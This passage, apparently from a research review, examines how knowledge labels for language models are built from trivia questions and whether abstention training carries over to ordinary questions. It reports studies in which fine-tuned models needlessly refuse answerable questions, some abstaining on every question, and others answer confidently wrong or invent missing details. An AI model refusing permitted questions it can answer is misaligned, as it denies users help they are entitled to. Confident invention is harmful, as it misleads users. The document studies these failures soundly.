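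Adding EG-E5's output to an uncertainty measure gave mixed results. Across the 30 combinations of measure and dataset, AUROC rose in 17, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 6. It did not rise for any measure on Natural Questions, which has the largest share of mutable questions of the six datasets (18%). It rose for three of the five measures on 2WikiMultihopQA, where almost every question is timeless and the classifier has very little to detect. Any real gain there probably came from something else that EG-E5 detects, such as the type of question.

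Six of the 16 successes are on another measure, AUPRC, whose values are hard to reconcile with the other results. AUPRC summarises how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct, and a random ordering scores about the overall share of correct answers. That share was about 17% on SQuAD, where one uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.67, clearly better than chance, but an AUPRC of 0.12, worse than a random ordering. The same mismatch appears on several other datasets.

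The AUPRC calculation may have ranked the answers in reverse. A higher value could then indicate a less informative method, which would explain why timelessness alone came first on four datasets.

Without AUPRC, 12 comparisons remain. Methods with timelessness came first in seven, by 0.01 to 0.03, tied in three, and lost in two. They had a slight advantage because there were six of them and only five methods without it. With 500 questions per dataset, gains this small could be due to chance.

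Pletenev and colleagues also say that a model is likely to answer a timeless question correctly, but their own accuracy figures contradict this for most of the datasets. Llama correctly answered 17.1% of the timeless questions in SQuAD and 11.3% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. The reference answer to a timeless question stays valid, but a developer still has to test the model on the question to find out whether it knows the answer.

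### Labels on filtered questions

Adversarial filtering removes questions that the filter model answers correctly, so a larger share of the remaining questions is labelled "unknown" for that model. Suppose a model always answers 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, never answers 300 correctly, and has a 60% chance on each of the other 200. With ten samples per question and a threshold of five correct answers, about 33% of the 1,000 are labelled "unknown".

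Now suppose the designer asks the model each question once and keeps only those it gets wrong. This keeps all 300 questions the model never answers correctly and about 80 of the 200 uncertain ones. The designer then labels about 82% of these 380 questions as unknown, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who trained the model to abstain using this set would show it far more refusals than its knowledge of the original questions justifies.

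The effect of filtering on another model depends on how much its knowledge overlaps with the filter model's. If the second model knows the answers to just as many of the 1,000 questions, but its knowledge is unrelated to the filter model's, it will still lack the answers to about 33% of the filtered questions. If the two models know exactly the same answers, that share rises to 82%. Most models probably fall in between, with close relatives of the filter model nearer 82%.

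A question can't be labelled "unknown" for one model just because the filter models missed it. FACTS Parametric kept only questions that all five of its filter models had missed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of them correctly without search.

Selecting questions that a model answers correctly distorts labels in the other direction. In a later run, Dutta and colleagues used 300 questions that had passed their audit. The share labelled as known rose from 16.1% in the original set to 36.7% for Qwen 3.5 4B, and from 20.9% to 35.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. But 62 of the 300 questions had been selected earlier because both models answered them correctly. If all 62 were labelled as known again, the shares among the other 238 were only about 20% and 18%, close to the original figures. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, which was not used in the screening, the share was 4.0% in the new set, compared with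 6.5% in the original.

To label what a second model knows, a developer has to repeat the sampling with that model, preferably on the candidate questions from before any filtering. Published datasets rarely include the rejected questions, so this often means collecting a new set.

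## Whether the labels hold for ordinary questions

Knowledge labels come from short, clear questions with one stable answer, but most questions people type are less tidy. A developer who relies on clean questions assumes that a model with a high score on them will also be accurate on other questions. A developer who uses these labels to train a model to abstain also assumes that it will abstain on untidy questions it can't answer and still answer the ones it can.

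### Short-question scores and other tests

Wei and colleagues wrote that it "remains an open research question" whether models that give accurate short answers also give accurate long ones. Scores published since then allow a partial comparison.

Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on four tests. FACTS Parametric is closed-book, while FACTS Search lets models look things up. FACTS Multimodal has questions about images, and FACTS Grounding requires long responses based on a supplied document. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' order on FACTS Parametric and their order on each of the other tests, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relationship.

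| Test compared with FACTS Parametric | Rank correlation, calculated from the published accuracies |
|---|---|
| FACTS Multimodal | 0.54 |
| FACTS Grounding | 0.28 |
| FACTS Search | 0.23 |

With 15 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The closed-book ranking is therefore a poor guide to how models rank on the search and document tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 came fourth on FACTS Parametric and fourteenth on FACTS Grounding.

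Filtering may explain part of the mismatch with FACTS Search. Its designers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, and for one group of questions they also removed those that a Gemini model could answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on the finished test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third from last. Without these two models, the correlation rises to 0.47. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro as well lowers it to 0.32, which shows how much one or two models can affect the result.

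How often a model declines to answer is more consistent across tests than its accuracy. Models' rates of declining on FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search have a rank correlation of 0.79. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45.1% of the questions from memory and 22.6% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% and 4.4%. But both tests consist of single-answer questions, so this consistency may not extend to other kinds of questions.

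Bang and colleagues compared short and long answers more directly. Their long-answer test has 250 prompts that each need at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. The score combines the share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, counted out of 32. Including the number of supported claims prevents a model from scoring well by writing one safe sentence.

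Across their 13 models, this score has a rank correlation of 0.60 with the share of short questions answered correctly, which is higher than most of the FACTS figures, perhaps because both tests measure recall of facts from Wikipedia. Some models still ranked very differently on the two tests. For example, Mistral-Nemo came sixth on short questions and twelfth on long ones, while Qwen2.5-14B came ninth on short questions and third on long ones.

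The models ranked in almost the same order by refusal rate on both tests, with a correlation of 0.95, but they refused far fewer of the long prompts.

| Model | Short questions declined | Long prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 0.1% |

Part of the drop in refusals comes from the choice of topics, because the long prompts leave out the more obscure half of the Wikipedia pages. A model writing a paragraph can also skip a detail it doesn't know, but when asked a short question it must either answer or decline. A refusal rate from short questions can therefore show which of two models is more cautious, but not how often either will decline in ordinary use.

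None of these comparisons measures errors on the questions that users send to a deployed model, which would be the most direct test.

### The same fact inside a longer question

Two tests that differ in format usually differ in their facts as well. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) avoids this by asking for the same facts in both short and long questions. For each of 600 Wikipedia topics, a language model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for all five facts. The researchers checked the questions by hand, then gave both versions to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

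For almost every model, the answers to the short and long questions were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. On most of the remaining facts, the model got the short question right and the long one wrong.

Suppose a model gets 45% of the facts right in short questions and 40% in long ones, and for 75% of the facts it is either right in both or wrong in both. Then it gets 15% of the facts right only in the short questions and 10% only in the long ones. If the short questions were used to label facts as "known", the model would get a third of those facts (15 out of 45) wrong in the long questions.

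Grading errors probably inflate that figure. The grading model's verdicts matched a human's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its mistakes on the two versions are unrelated, they make about 12% of truly matching pairs look mismatched. Correcting for this lowers the mismatch in the example from 25% to about 17%, and lowers the share of failing "known" labels to about a quarter. The team also collected only one response to each question, so labels based on repeated samples might fail less often.

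Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact in the long question to 30.1% for the fifth. It also depended on the previous answers. After four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, compared with only 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely.

Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half of the topics come from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a model that has just stated four facts correctly is probably writing about a famous subject. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found little sign of momentum in two models' long responses. An error was only weakly linked to the accuracy of the next statement, and not to that of later ones. The paper attributes the extra errors in longer responses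 mainly to models running out of facts they know. A short question can test whether a model knows a particular fact, but not whether it will stop writing when it runs out of facts.

### Training a model to abstain

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual way of training with knowledge labels, which is to fine-tune the model to answer questions labelled "known" and decline those labelled "unknown". Some teams instead train the model on pairs of responses to prefer an admission of ignorance over a wrong answer. Others have it answer every question and then add "sure" or "unsure". After such training, a model may still decline too often or too rarely. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned through fine-tuning carried over poorly to other subjects, and other work in which fine-tuning weakened a model's ability to abstain.

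*DeclineCraft* (2026) measures how many good answers a model can lose in this way. Its 1,000 questions test whether a model abstains when neither the documents it receives nor its own memory provides the answer. The table shows two models fine-tuned to abstain.

| Model | Correct abstentions before fine-tuning | Correct abstentions after | Answerable questions attempted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% | 89.3% | 43.6% |
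| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% | 89.7% | 42.7% |

Every other setup in the comparison attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions. The 3B model declined 395 answerable questions, including about 170 (43.2%) that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. The 7B model declined 401, including about 210 (52.4%) that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Testing for transfer requires training a model on one kind of question and testing it on another. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a document, and some of the questions have no valid answer. For example, one asks who Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967, but she had divorced in 1965.

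The team then tested the models on SQuAD v2, whose questions also come with a passage that may not contain the answer, and on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. The table shows results for SQuAD v2 and MMLU after training on TimeQA's easier questions. "Supervised" means the model learned to imitate reference answers. "Reinforcement" means it first imitated worked examples and then learned from rewards for its own responses. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

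| Model and training | SQuAD v2: unanswerable questions declined | SQuAD v2: needless refusals | MMLU: unanswerable questions declined | MMLU: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 82.7% | 1,047 | 7.5% | 103 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 68.7% | 665 | 11.7% | 133 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement | 0.7% | 4 | 3.3% | 1 |
| 7B, before | 12.6% | 19 | 7.1% | 60 |
| 7B, supervised | 69.4% | 330 | 17.4% | 92 |

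The 7B model improved greatly on SQuAD v2, whose format resembles that of the training questions. On MMLU it made 25 more correct abstentions and 32 more needless ones. Zhou and colleagues say that supervised training on the easier questions consistently increased correct abstentions, but the 1.5B model made fewer on SQuAD v2 after this training. They conclude that abstention is hard to transfer to other domains.

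The results for reinforcement learning may have more to do with the reward than with transfer. A correct abstention earned 1 point and a correct answer up to 2, and only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell which questions were unanswerable would earn 0.124 points per question if it always abstained, and 1.75 points (2 × 0.876) times its accuracy on the answerable questions if it always answered. Ignoring partial credit, always answering earns more if that accuracy is above about 7%.

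When the team raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model began to abstain on every question. The same calculation suggests this was because answering now beats abstaining only at an accuracy above 50%, and the model's exact-match score on the original mix had been 43%.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging signs of transfer. They trained Qwen3 models only on maths problems, without labelling which ones were too hard. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention *c* and a wrong answer 0, so abstaining is worthwhile when the chance of being right is below *c*.

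Training a model directly on these rewards sometimes made it abstain on every problem. Once nearly all its responses are abstentions, it produces too few correct answers to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of a correct answer) + *c* × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to answer. Suppose a model is right with probability *q* whenever it answers, and can choose only how often to answer. The quantity is then highest if the model always answers when *q* ≥ *c*, and answers a fraction (1 − *c*) / (1 − *q*) of the time when *q* < *c*. Under this rule, its chance of giving a wrong answer never exceeds 1 − *c*.

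The team trained one model at five values of *c* and marked each with a sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for 0.8. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the 4B model's wrong answers fell from 79.1% at *c* = 0 to 8.9% at *c* = 0.8, while its correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

They then tested this model on AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets about subjects including history, medicine and moral dilemmas. It mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should not. The average F1 score for abstention was 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 and 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size.

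These scores are less impressive when compared with the score of a model that always abstains. In the sample that Arora and colleagues used, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so such a model would have precision of 0.447, recall of 1 and F1 of about 0.62. The comparison is approximate because the published scores are averages over datasets with different shares of unanswerable questions. Still, much of the increase between the two settings could come from abstaining more often on all questions, answerable or not.

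The comparison may have favoured the trained model because its prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if it was not confident, while the general-purpose model went through AbstentionBench's own evaluation procedure. But AbstentionBench counts an abstention as wrong if the question has an answer, even if the question is too hard for a small model. This penalises a model trained to decline such questions.

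Neither experiment used knowledge labels from timeless trivia. Zhou and colleagues' labels record whether a document contains the answer to a question, and Arora and colleagues used rewards for maths. Their results show what can happen when models trained to abstain are given new kinds of questions, but they don't directly test whether labels from a dataset like SimpleQA would carry over to ordinary questions.

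### Needless refusals and confident errors

The likely type of error depends on why a question is untidy. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared standard uncertainty measures on several kinds of questions and found opposite problems.

- *Several right answers*: uncertainty can be high even if every response is correct, as with the question of where the Obamas met. A model trained to abstain when uncertain might decline such a question needlessly.
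- *Ambiguous wording*: a model often settles on one interpretation and answers confidently. Asked for the capital of Georgia, it may say "Atlanta" every time and never mention the country. Uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the models got wrong, so a threshold that catches wrong answers would miss many ambiguous ones.

Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because a lower tolerance for uncertainty would catch more ambiguous questions but also cause more refusals where several answers are right. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that the usual uncertainty measures, even combined, don't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge. A separate ambiguity classifier gave additional information about when a model would be wrong. A developer could use such a classifier to decide when the model should ask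 what the user means.

Better recall can make models less likely to abstain when a question's answer has changed. AbstentionBench includes FreshQA and treats a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the model's knowledge cutoff. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on FreshQA tended to abstain less often when they should have. But on maths problems with missing information, the more accurate models abstained more often.

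FreshQA is a hard test of abstention because a model's training data can't show which answers changed after training ended, so the model can only identify answers that might have changed. AbstentionBench counts caveats as abstention, so a model could pass by warning that its information may be out of date.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models did nearly perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions that lack necessary details about the patient. False premises, subjective questions and missing information remained difficult even for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall. When the models did abstain, they were usually right to. Their main fault was answering when they shouldn't, whereas the fine-tuned models in *DeclineCraft* mostly erred by declining questions they should have answered.

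Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built on. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Arora and colleagues' model also reasoned before answering, but its training rewarded abstention, so the reward may matter more than the reasoning. The model that judged whether a response was an abstention was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences on AbstentionBench may not be reliable.

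### A signal of uncertainty or a mark of obscurity

Abstention should carry over if training teaches a model to use a general signal of its own uncertainty. Of these experiments, Arora and colleagues' provide the best evidence for this. Their model was trained only on maths, so it could not have learned which trivia questions look obscure, yet its caution settings still affected how often it declined questions about other subjects.

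A model might instead learn what unknown trivia questions look like. In a dataset filtered for difficulty, questions labelled "unknown" often ask for exact dates or concern little-known people. A model could reduce its errors on such a dataset by declining questions with those features. On ordinary questions, it would then decline to give obscure facts it knows and confidently give wrong answers about famous subjects.

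Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Bang and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models declined more questions about obscure Wikipedia pages, but models also know less about those pages. Arora and colleagues showed that their model's caution wasn't caused by signs that a question was obscure trivia, but they didn't rule out a general tendency to abstain more.

*DeclineCraft* provides some evidence that abstention can be poorly targeted. The answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined were only slightly harder than average for the other models, which averaged 65.7% accuracy on them and 68.5% on all the answerable questions. The declined questions may have been harder for Trust-Align itself, so a better check would compare its earlier version's accuracy on the questions it later declined with that version's accuracy on those it still attempted.

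A developer can separate the two explanations by testing the model on facts it knows and facts it doesn't know, about both famous and obscure subjects. Sampling the model's answers repeatedly before the abstention training shows which facts it knows. The developer can estimate fame with Bang and colleagues' measure, which uses the links between Wikipedia pages to estimate a page's importance. A model that uses its own uncertainty should decline questions about facts it doesn't know, whether the subject is famous or obscure. If the model has instead learned to recognize signs of obscurity, it will decline questions about obscure subjects even when it knows the answers.

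### A test with matched questions

Testing transfer directly requires pairs of questions about the same subject, one clean and one closer to what a person would type. Each kind of untidiness needs its own pairs and its own rule for what counts as a good response.

| Kind | Clean version | Natural version | Good responses to the natural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What is the capital of the US state of Georgia? | What is the capital of Georgia? | Both capitals, one capital with the place made clear, or a request to clarify |
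| Several right answers | In which city did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? | Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? | The city, the law firm or both |
| Mutable | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres in 2023? | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres most recently? | The current winner, or the latest one the model knows, with its year |
| False premise | Which Grand Slam tournament did Novak Djokovic miss in January 2022? | Which round did Djokovic lose in at the 2022 Australian Open? | A statement that he did not play |
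| Several facts | Five separate questions | One question asking for all five facts | Each fact graded separately |

Existing datasets contain much of the material. Min and colleagues' clarified questions could serve as the clean versions of ambiguous ones, although *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* points out that the dataset doesn't mark which words cause the ambiguity. Someone would have to write clean versions of FreshQA's mutable and false-premise questions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' questions already come in short and long forms.

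The test would then have four steps:

1. **Label the clean versions.** The developer samples the original model's answers to each clean question before any difficulty filter. These questions stay out of the training set.
2. **Train two models.** One learns to abstain from knowledge labels on other clean questions. The other is a control that learns from the same questions with the same number of refusals, but with the refusals assigned at random.
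3. **Ask all three models both versions.** Graders mark each response as good, wrong or a needless refusal, following the rules in the table. They also note whether a wrong answer came with a warning.
4. **Report each kind separately.** The results include accuracy and refusals on both versions, before and after training.

The control matters because any training that makes a model abstain more often will prevent some errors. If random refusals prevent as many errors and lose as many correct answers, the model has learned nothing useful from the labels about which questions it can answer correctly.

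Two rates show which way transfer fails. The *needless refusal rate* is the share of natural questions that a model declines although it knew the answer to the clean version. The *confident error rate* is the share that it answers wrongly and without warning when it didn't know the answer to the clean version. The developer can measure how much of the benefit carries over with

*R* = (fall in confident errors on natural versions) / (fall in confident errors on clean versions).

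Suppose training reduces confident errors from 70% to 20% on the clean versions and from 70% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. Then *R* is 15/50, so 30% of the benefit carries over.

The developer should decide what counts as failure before running the test. Reasonable criteria would be any of the following:

- *R* is below 0.5 for any kind of question.
- For facts the model knows, the gap between its refusal rates on natural and clean versions grows by more than 5 percentage points after training.
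- The control model does as well as the model trained on real labels.

The exact limits are a matter of judgment. A medical service might set stricter limits on confident errors than a trivia app would. About 1,000 pairs of each kind would give a useful estimate of the gap in refusals. If a model declines just one of the two versions in 20% of the pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 2.8 percentage points. Estimating how much the gap changed during training would take more pairs, because the original model's gap is also uncertain.

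An overall refusal rate could hide both types of failure. If training raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on questions with several right answers and lowered it by 10 points on ambiguous ones, the average over equal numbers of each would not change. To estimate the effect in actual use, the developer would also have to weight the results by how often each kind of question appears in the service's traffic, and test a sample of real questions that combine several kinds.
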